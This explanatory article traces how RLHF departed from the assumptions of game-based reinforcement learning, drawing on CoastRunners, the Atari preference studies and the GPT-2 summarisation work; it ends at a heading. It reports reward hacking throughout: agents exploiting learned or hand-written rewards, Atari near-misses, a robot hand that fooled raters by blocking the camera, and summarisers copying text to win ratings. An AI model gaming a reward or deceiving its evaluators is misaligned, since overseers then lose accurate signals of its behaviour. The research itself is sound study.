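# Why reinforcement learning's game assumptions failed when language models were trained on human preferences

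## What games gave reinforcement learning, and how preference training works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score for what it did, and the training algorithm adjusts it to score higher next time. In the 2010s researchers combined this old idea with large neural networks to create deep reinforcement learning, which they developed mainly on games. Since 2019 they have used the same family of algorithms on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A conversation has no score, so developers ask people which of several answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or more simply, preference training. The algorithms needed few changes, but several conditions that hold in nearly every game do not hold in preference training,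 and this caused much of the later trouble.

### One game of Pong

Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is enough to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The player moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left. In the version researchers use now, the player has six joystick actions and sees a screen of 210 by 160 pixels, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page. The player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by letting it past their own.

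The *policy* chooses the moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a map from each state of the game to a probability for every action. In Pong, for a given position of the ball and paddle, the policy might move the paddle up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number the policy is trained to maximise. In Pong, the reward is the change in score from one frame to the next, so it is almost always zero. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the opening serve until the game is over, and a *reset* returns the game to the start for another attempt.

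Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced the software that turned these old cartridges into a research tool. It runs an emulator of the console, passes joystick moves in and screen images out, tracks the score and detects the end of the game. A year later Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train the first deep network that learned to play directly from the pixels. Their system, DQN, takes in the last four frames and estimates the total reward that will follow each available action. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random so that it can discover better actions. All its moves are random at the start of training, and one in ten is random after the first million frames.

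Learning consists of correcting those estimates. After a move, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a target:

reward just received + γ × (best estimate for the next screen)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The algorithm then shifts the estimate toward the target. Over many updates, this carries the value of a point back to the moves that set it up, even though the point can come thousands of steps later. DQN used the same network design and settings for every game, and it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that by 2020 researchers had a system that succeeded across 57 games.

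### Four assumptions

Much of this depended on the nature of games. Four features of the Atari set-up matter for the later work on preference training.

The reward in these games is fixed, and the player cannot change how it is calculated. The emulator works out the score, and the network can affect that score only by moving a joystick. Lambert (2026) slightly overstates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describing the reward in standard reinforcement learning as a static part of the environment that even the designer cannot alter. Mnih and colleagues did alter it. During training, they counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that one learning rate would suit all seven games, and they accepted that DQN could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. But they set this rule once, before training began, so the same play always earned the same reward.

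The rules are also *stationary*, meaning that they do not change over time. The ball bounces the same way in the five-thousandth episode as in the first. The original Atari software was completely deterministic, and Machado and colleagues worried that a program could reach a high score by memorising one good sequence of moves. Their remedy was to make the console repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, whatever the player chose. This is now the default setting, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. The game is still stationary, because the probability is the same in every episode. DQN relies on this when it learns from past play. It stores the most recent million frames of experience, each with the reward that followed, and trains on random samples from the store. An old reward is as useful as a new one only if the rule that produced it has not changed.

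Restarting a game also takes almost no effort. The Atari emulator can reset a game on command, or save a position and return to it. It runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, against 60 on a real console. In their own benchmark, Bellemare and colleagues gave each learner 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes. That is up to 17 days of continuous play, which the emulator can run in a little over four hours at top speed. A robot can't be reset on command. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists learning without resets among the requirements for a practical system, because outside the laboratory each reset would need either heavy engineering or a person to put the objects back.

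Finally, a game has a clear win condition, so the score shows who won without human judgment. Researchers therefore used the score both to train the player and to evaluate it, and a rising score meant the player was getting better.

Researchers were aware of this. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argued in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that the field's successes rested on assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Data is effectively unlimited in a simulator and bad moves have no consequences, but in a working system equipment wears out, exploration costs money, and the people in charge often cannot write down what they want. They had cooling plants and recommender systems in mind, but one of the nine difficulties they listed, reward functions that are unspecified or combine several goals, also fits chatbots rather well.

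### The boat that did not finish the race

The fourth assumption did not always hold even in games. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race and put the game into an internal benchmark.

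The trained boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. But it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

DeepMind (2020) explains the episode as a failure of *reward shaping*, the practice of rewarding a learner for intermediate steps because a single reward at the finish line is too rare to learn from. Shaping is safe when the reward matches the change in some measure of progress, since a boat that circles back to where it began then loses whatever reward it gained. The CoastRunners targets gave rewards again on every lap, and that changed which behaviour was best. On this account, the learning algorithm worked correctly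 and found the best policy for the reward it had.

The Atari collection had less dramatic cases. Machado and colleagues mention games in which a player can ignore what a human would call the goal and collect points by repeating a loop of small rewards. Bellemare and colleagues had to allow for a Tennis player that could prolong the game forever by refusing to serve. They also found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, doing nothing scored better than any of the learning agents they trained, because a player who stays out of the game loses no points.

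In CoastRunners, the reward was fixed, the boat could not tamper with it, the rules stayed the same and races could be repeated freely, yet the reward was still wrong. The game did make the mistake easy to catch, because anyone who watched for a minute could see that the boat was not heading for the finish line. One of the remedies OpenAI proposed was to have people evaluate the boat's behaviour. It thought that even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling.

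### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training is a procedure built on that idea. Researchers first tried it on deep networks in 2017 and 2018, with agents that played Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) developed the version for text that later systems adopted. They started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that had learned to continue text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers today usually start with a model that has also been trained on example answers. According to Lambert, this first stage used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed.

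The model receives a prompt and samples several answers, which differ because it picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns. Ziegler and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt, but most later projects use two.

**Compare.** A *rater*, who may be a paid labeler or an ordinary user, picks the best response, and that choice is recorded as a *preference label*. The label holds less detail than a mark out of ten, but Ziegler and colleagues found that people asked for absolute numbers could not make fine distinctions consistently. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers.

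**Fit a reward model.** People are far too slow to judge every answer that training will produce, so a second network learns to predict their choices. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

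Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. For choices among four answers, Ziegler and colleagues used an extension of this formula, in which each answer's chance of being chosen is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four.

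Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices that raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice, so it is largest when the network was confident in the other answer. If the network scores answer A one point above answer B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B.

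The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. The scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 for a single answer means little without knowing what other answers to that prompt would get. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by giving the starting model's own answers an average score of 0 and a variance of 1, a step that Pong scores don't need.

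Reinforcement learning then optimises the language model, which becomes the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer. For their simpler tasks, which asked for text in a given style, they got good results from 5,000 human comparisons, or about 400 scored answers per comparison. The method's economics depend on that ratio, and so does its main weakness, because for nearly every answer the policy learns from a prediction of what people would prefer rather than from their actual judgements.

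The prediction is reliable only for text like the text that raters saw. For this reason Ziegler and colleagues did not maximise the score alone. They maximised

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ρ(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is the *KL penalty*. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. Suppose the policy has come to give some answer 100 times as often as the starting model did. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 from its score. If the reward model rates it a full point above the alternatives, the move still pays. With β at 0.5 the deduction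 is 2.3, and it does not.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent, so they asked raters to judge only style. To study the penalty in a controlled test, they replaced the human with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always chose the more positive text. The further they let the policy move from the starting model, the more reward it received and the less natural its writing became. They expected a policy with no limit to produce incoherent text. Runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so for some experiments they fixed the distance and adjusted β to maintain it.

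DQN needed no limit on how far it moved from its starting point when it learned Pong, because it began as a random network with nothing worth preserving. The game's score was correct for every position it could reach, including ones no human player had ever seen. In preference training, the starting model is worth preserving, and the reward can be trusted only for outputs close to what that model would produce. How quickly the reward becomes unreliable beyond that range has to be measured.

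### Training on the labels directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative to this cumbersome pipeline that removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the policy maximising Ziegler's objective gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). Rearranging this shows that a policy implies a score for every answer, equal to β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity is hard to compute, but it cancels because Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore puts the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the preference labels. The starting model stays in the formula, and *A Survey of Direct Preference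 Optimization* (2025) describes the KL limit as implicit in it.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the PPO pipeline on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with much less computation. Lambert nonetheless reports that methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better, for reasons the literature has not fully explained. The difference between the methods matters less for the comparison with games, because DPO still takes people's choices as its only evidence of quality. In its basic form, it takes them from a fixed batch collected before training starts.

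### Costs, rewards and preferences

In his textbook, Lambert compares standard reinforcement learning with preference training and identifies three main changes. A learned reward model replaces the environment's reward function. An answer does not determine the next prompt the way a move in Pong determines the next screen. And the reward arrives once for the whole answer, which the algorithm treats as a single action. Lambert reasonably presents the first change as partly a gain, since the designer now has a say in what the reward is. No one has written a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, so without a learned reward there would be nothing to train on.

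In an earlier paper, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that the method conflates three things with separate histories. *Costs* come from control engineering. They are physical quantities, such as the energy a machine uses, with a minimum that can be specified. *Rewards* come from the psychology of conditioning, by way of mathematics that assumes the same action in the same state always returns the same value. *Preferences* belong to people. They drift with experience and depend on who is choosing and how the choice is presented; a rater's taste may shift while they label a long series of examples. Unlike most cost and reward functions, a model of human preferences cannot single out some behaviour as the best possible.

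On their account, preference training applied an optimiser built for costs and rewards to preferences, on the working assumption that this shift would do no harm. Lambert says more bluntly in *Lecture 8*, a talk from the course that accompanies his book, that the field inherited reinforcement learning's optimisers without the guarantees.

The remark about guarantees is somewhat overstated, because deep reinforcement learning had already largely given them up. Mnih and colleagues built DQN by combining Q-learning with a neural network, even though they knew of results showing that such a combination could diverge. Instead of a proof, they had Atari scores, which they could trust as a record of how each game had gone. Losing that kind of score seems more serious than losing the guarantees. The argument is also historical and conceptual. Lambert and colleagues ran no experiments for it, so it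 gives reasons to expect trouble but no estimate of how much.

It also leaves out part of why the method works as well as it does. Developers often use a *frozen* reward model, one that receives no new labels while the policy trains against it. During that run, the optimiser is back in something very like a game, with a fixed rule that can turn any answer into a number whenever one is needed. This gives the mathematics the stable function it requires. But the people whose judgments the function represents may disagree with one another, change their minds or be misled by a fluent mistake, and the score will not change. Even careful raters often disagree. When Ziegler and his co-authors labeled four-way comparisons themselves, they chose the same answer only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

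| What a game provides | What takes its place in preference training |
|---|---|
| A fixed reward that the player cannot alter | A reward model fitted to a limited set of labels, reliable only near the text that raters saw; the policy's answers can also influence the raters |
| Rules that stay the same | Raters whose standards can drift, behind a reward model that stands still until someone retrains it |
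| Resets at almost no cost | Prompts that developers can replay freely, and new human judgments that they must pay for |
| A score that shows who won | A rater's choice between answers, with which another careful rater may disagree |

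## Atari agents trained on human comparisons, 2017–2018

Researchers first tried preference training with deep networks on tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent, asked people to compare clips of its behaviour, and then checked the score to see how well the agent had learned. A chatbot has no such score to check, so the Atari studies are still some of the clearest evidence of what goes wrong when human judgments replace a game's reward.

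Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) published the first study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, as a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They were interested in tasks where people can recognize good performance but can't easily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints. Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so they asked people to judge less than 1% of it and trained a reward model to score the rest.

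### How the raters taught the agents

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent played and improved its policy using the reward model's predictions, the software sent pairs of clips from that play to a rater, and the reward model trained on the rater's answers. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The rater could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

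Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari the researchers also asked them to play the game for five minutes. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average, so a training run required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of play, and a clip's total was the sum of its rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged the outputs. They also sent raters the pairs of clips on which these networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

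The other addition was an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows, but people occasionally press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The assumption changes a predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. Suppose the network rates one clip 10 points above another and the rater picks the lower one. The penalty for that label is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the learned rewards less.

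In other runs, the researchers replaced the human rater with a *synthetic oracle*, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training on the true reward. With 1,400 oracle labels, the agents did slightly better than ordinary training, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward. Depending on the task, one oracle label was as useful as one to two human labels. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which did better with human labels, apparently because the raters' instructions told them to prefer clips where it stood upright.

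The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. Human raters supplied 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and in most games agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the oracle's labels or slightly worse, often about what the oracle achieved with 40% fewer labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat one trained on the real score. An agent moving at random rarely passes another car and so gets almost no reward, but raters gave it credit for getting closer. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the oracle had three runs in Atari and five in the robot tasks, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

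The method also worked on tasks that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for comparison, and it produced a much less elegant backflip.

### Which game assumptions the authors had already dropped

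Christiano's team knew that a learned reward, unlike a game score, would change during training. The reward model was updated as labels came in, so the same play could earn different rewards at different times. They therefore chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly from recent play and cope better with a changing reward. For the robots, they also adjusted the bonus for trying varied actions, because an agent that settles too early on one behaviour will not detect that the reward has changed. On Atari, they trained the reward model only on the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels would not outweigh new ones.

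In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) got a relative of DQN to work with a reward model that changed during training. DQN had looked like a bad fit because the rewards in its store of past play would go out of date. They left rewards out of the store and used the current reward model to score each old move whenever the algorithm drew it from memory, so a changing reward was manageable as long as a program could recompute it.

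Christiano and colleagues also partly gave up the convenience of resets. Some earlier work on preferences assumed that researchers could put the system into any state they liked, so a rater could compare two attempts from the same starting position. Christiano and colleagues instead showed raters clips that generally began from different positions, and one might show an agent on a later level or with more lives. They told raters to ignore how the agent had got there and judge only what happened in the clip.

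"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also hid the ends of episodes from its agents. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can work out without human help that falling matters. For the robots, the paper therefore replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In Atari, the emulator still restarted the game, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over. The paper also blacked out the score on the screen.

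This made the test of human feedback fair, but it removed something useful. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air or the game ends. The agents that Ibarz's team trained never learned to surface, because the extra time to shoot enemies was worth more than the small penalty for ending a game. They scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true reward with normal episodes. Comparisons were also bad at conveying how much more the rescued divers were worth than another shot fish, because a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100.

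### Why the Pong agent stopped trying to score

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the labels at the start of training. Performance was poor, and some of the Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The likely sequence begins with an untrained agent moving at random, so raters see it miss most balls and hardly ever win a point. Their early labels provide plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about scoring. An agent trained on them learns to return the ball. Once it can do that reliably, it spends its time in long rallies, which no rater has judged, so the reward model has to extrapolate their value.

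*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the reward model's guesses can be too high, and that in this case it rated hitting the ball back and forth above either winning or losing the point. The original paper describes the problem slightly differently, as a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. Either error is enough to produce the behaviour, and both accounts give the same cause. The reward model was still as accurate as before on the early clips, but the agent had improved and no longer played the way it did in them.

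Unlike a network that recognises photographs, a reward predictor affects which data it receives next, because the agent goes wherever the predicted reward is high. Labels collected later in training would have included comparisons between rallies and won points, and a rater would easily have chosen the won points.

### Frozen reward models in nine games

Ibarz and colleagues examined this problem more directly. They used up to 6,800 labels per run and nine Atari games, including three chosen because random play almost never finds a reward. Before any preference training, the agent learned to imitate recorded games by an expert player. It then played for 50 million steps in 500 rounds. The reward model stayed fixed within each round and trained on new labels between rounds, but human raters caught up on labeling only about every 12 rounds, or six hours. The researchers collected labels in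 batches, but often enough that they called the process online.

The combination beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It also beat the human expert in Pong and Enduro, but the Pong result is less impressive because the expert had lost by an average of eight points.

In the more important experiment, run after training, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising while the true score collapsed. Researchers later measured this pattern in detail in language models.

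*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases compiled by DeepMind researchers, describes the agents' behavior. In Hero, the agent fired shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it made the moves that normally lead to picking up a key but did not pick it up. In Private Eye, it kept nearly catching a suspect.

The way raters labeled the clips helps explain these near misses. Each label covers 25 steps of play and doesn't show which step earned the preference. If raters usually prefer clips in which a spider dies, the reward model can fit the labels by splitting the reward among the approach, the shot and the kill. This makes little difference over a long stretch of normal play, because approaches and kills occur together, and Ibarz and colleagues found that learned and true rewards matched better over 1,000 steps than over 25. But an agent that can approach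 without killing can collect the approach reward repeatedly, exploiting a learned reward much as the CoastRunners agent exploited a hand-written one in the lagoon.

These frozen reward models had flaws even though the oracle had supplied only correct labels, so careless raters were not the cause.

Online training closed these loopholes through the ordinary labeling process. An agent that found a loophole used it often, so it soon appeared in the clips randomly chosen for comparison. The near miss then lost to a clip with a real hit, and the next version of the reward model gave it less reward. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score dip temporarily during online runs as predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

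This repair works only if the rater can see the trick. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it. More labels from raters who were fooled would have strengthened this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

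### Does the reward model learn the task?

The frozen test suggests that, even in the successful runs, the reward model may not have learned the goal of the game and may only have guided one particular agent from one stage to the next. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method that works only in this way is not really learning a reward function.

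They repeated the test with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They kept the number of comparisons the same but collected them while the original agent trained for between one and eight million steps. Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. They explained that a skilled agent produces mostly skilled behaviour to label, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with. Too many of the labels came late in training, which was the opposite of the problem in Pong.

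In a small grid world, averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because the networks rarely made the same large overestimate in states the labels did not cover. Ibarz's team had dropped the ensemble because it slowed their updates and did not help them choose clips. It is unknown whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures in Hero or Private Eye. McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple, and the harm from longer training did not clearly appear in the grid world.

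More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward function and corrects it using feedback. New agents trained on the corrected versions came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps, which implies that the reward is safe only for about as much optimisation as it has been tested against.

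### When raters tried to encourage the agent

In 2017, OpenAI suggested that people sometimes shape a reward better than whoever wrote the game's scoring, and results in Enduro and Ant seemed to support this. Ibarz and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Agents trained on human labels did better than those trained on an oracle's labels, which were based on the game's score, only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

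Random mistakes explain some of this. The raters mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but when the researchers added errors at that rate to the oracle's answers, most games were hardly affected and only Montezuma's Revenge suffered badly. Raters who were trying to help caused bigger problems. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart.

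Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, although it should have helped most in games where rewards are hard to find. The reward model's input was only the last four frames, so it could learn that heading for a certain door looks good, but not that the agent had already done so fifty times. Raters meant to encourage the agent to keep going, but it could collect reward indefinitely by repeating the same approach. The expert's recorded games were a much better guide to exploration, and agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without them.

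Calling all of this human error is a little unfair. The researchers took the game's score as the truth, so they counted any rater who cared about something else as wrong. A rater who dislikes watching the character die has a reasonable preference, even if they did not intend for the character to stand still.

### A program in place of the rater

Most runs in both studies used the oracle because it answers immediately, costs nothing and gives correct labels, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. But using it leaves out much of what makes human feedback difficult.

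*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested learning from imperfect simulated raters, who choose partly at random, pay more attention to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which nothing good happens, call close cases a tie, or give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Two leading methods coped well with skipped pairs and ties, and on a hard walking task raters who skipped pairs or called ties were more useful than perfect ones. Both methods often did poorly with wrong answers, whereas a similar error rate did little harm in most Atari games. This difference suggests that tolerance for mistakes depends on the task and the algorithm.

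People can also disagree with the score without making a mistake. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robot study with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the *lower* true reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect, even though the true reward was displayed above each clip as a guide for doubtful cases. An oracle that makes random errors would pick the lower-scoring clip occasionally, but not most of the time for a particular kind of movement.

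Text has no game score, so a simulated rater has to be another model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared simulated raters with real ones. With human labels, answers improved for a time and then got worse as training continued. This decline did not appear with the simplest simulated rater, which used GPT-4's preferences directly, and the researchers reproduced it only by mixing several simulated raters and adding noise. A method that looks safe with a very consistent simulated rater may therefore not be safe with people. Noise is not necessary for reward hacking, though, because the frozen Atari models had failed on perfect labels.

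*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) continues this practice with language models of 9 billion parameters. It replaces the raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model's choices are probably closer to a person's than those of a program that reads an Atari score. But they follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and if the reward model has blind spots, an evaluation that relies on it will share them.

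### What carried over to language models

The work on text reused much of this method, including comparisons instead of scores, the reward model, the rescaling of its output, and policy-gradient training. Ibarz's agents learned from expert examples first and preferences afterwards, which resembles how developers train chatbots now.

Ziegler and his colleagues found it harder to keep collecting labels throughout training when they tried it with text in 2019. A frozen reward model is somewhat less dangerous with text than in the Atari test, because the language model starts out producing the kind of text that raters have judged, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from that. The Atari agents had no such penalty, and new agents had to learn what to do in situations that the labels barely covered.

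Cost was already an issue in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. Each label took a few seconds, while a rater who has to read two long answers and check their facts needs far more time.

In Hero, the researchers could plot the predicted reward and the game's hidden score on the same graph and see them diverge. Someone training a chatbot has no such score, only the predicted reward, which looks equally good whether the answers are improving or the model has found an equivalent of Hero's near miss. To find out which, they have to pay people to judge new answers.

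## GPT-2 summaries that copied their sources, 2019–2020

The team that ran the 2017 Atari study saw language as the next step. Paul Christiano, the study's first author, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he tried a prototype that year with an older type of language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team at OpenAI got the method to work on text in 2019. On simple style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 labels to train models whose writing raters preferred to the original GPT-2's in 86% to 88% of cases. Summaries took 60,000 labels per model, and the raters liked the results much more than the researchers did.

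### Summaries by copying

The team trained one model to summarise Reddit posts and another to summarise CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Both began as a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The software cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens. Freelancers working for Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. For comparison, the researchers kept the human-written summaries in the datasets, which were the posters' own TL;DRs for Reddit and came from the news sites' highlights for the articles.

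In the final evaluation, raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the model had copied most of its sentences whole from the source, 71% of them on Reddit and 98% on news.

The model was trained with 60,000 labels over 2 million episodes, but raters slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source text, which take no training to produce. They chose those sentences over the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

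The copying was selective. The news model began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The Reddit model also skipped openings like "hi" and "so". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but they could not attribute this selectivity to the reward model, because the original GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

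Copying also kept the summaries true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only claims the source supported:

| Model | Sentences copied whole (Reddit / news) | Accurate summaries out of 30 (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| GPT-2 trained on preferences | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
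| GPT-2 trained on both | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

The models that used their own words often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into something false.

### Were the raters wrong?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Raters had instructions to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but no instructions about copying. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence. Those summaries were accurate, so raters chose them, and training made copying more common. On this account, the raters followed their instructions, but the instructions were incomplete.

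Raters preferred copied sentences even to summaries written by people, which this does not explain. The researchers read the human-written summaries and thought they were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that raters wanted to work as fast as possible, so they picked whichever summary copied. Checking that a sentence appears in the article is quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires reading the article properly. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the raters' choices and not from watching them work.

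*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives some reason to trust the raters' judgments on news. Carefully trained raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments and examined closely the 20 in which the raters had favored the opening sentences most strongly. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because it was meant for someone who had already seen the headline. Ten of the 20 summaries included information that was not in the article. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the raters had been reasonable, so part of that 84% probably reflects weak human-written summaries.

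For the Reddit summaries, the shortcut is a better explanation. The 2019 raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, whereas the trained raters of 2020 rated simple copying poorly. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the 2019 data included a summary that reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", while the 2020 team had filtered out many of the worst ones.

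Ziegler and colleagues hired the same pool of raters to train the model and to judge it, a practice they call "perilous" because a high win rate shows only that the model has learned what these raters choose. In the Atari studies, researchers could check the agent's performance against the game's hidden score. Here the nearest equivalent was ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one. The preference-trained models scored lower on ROUGE than GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries, but raters preferred their summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 80% on news. ROUGE is crude, though, and would penalise a good summary that used different words.

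### How often the raters agreed

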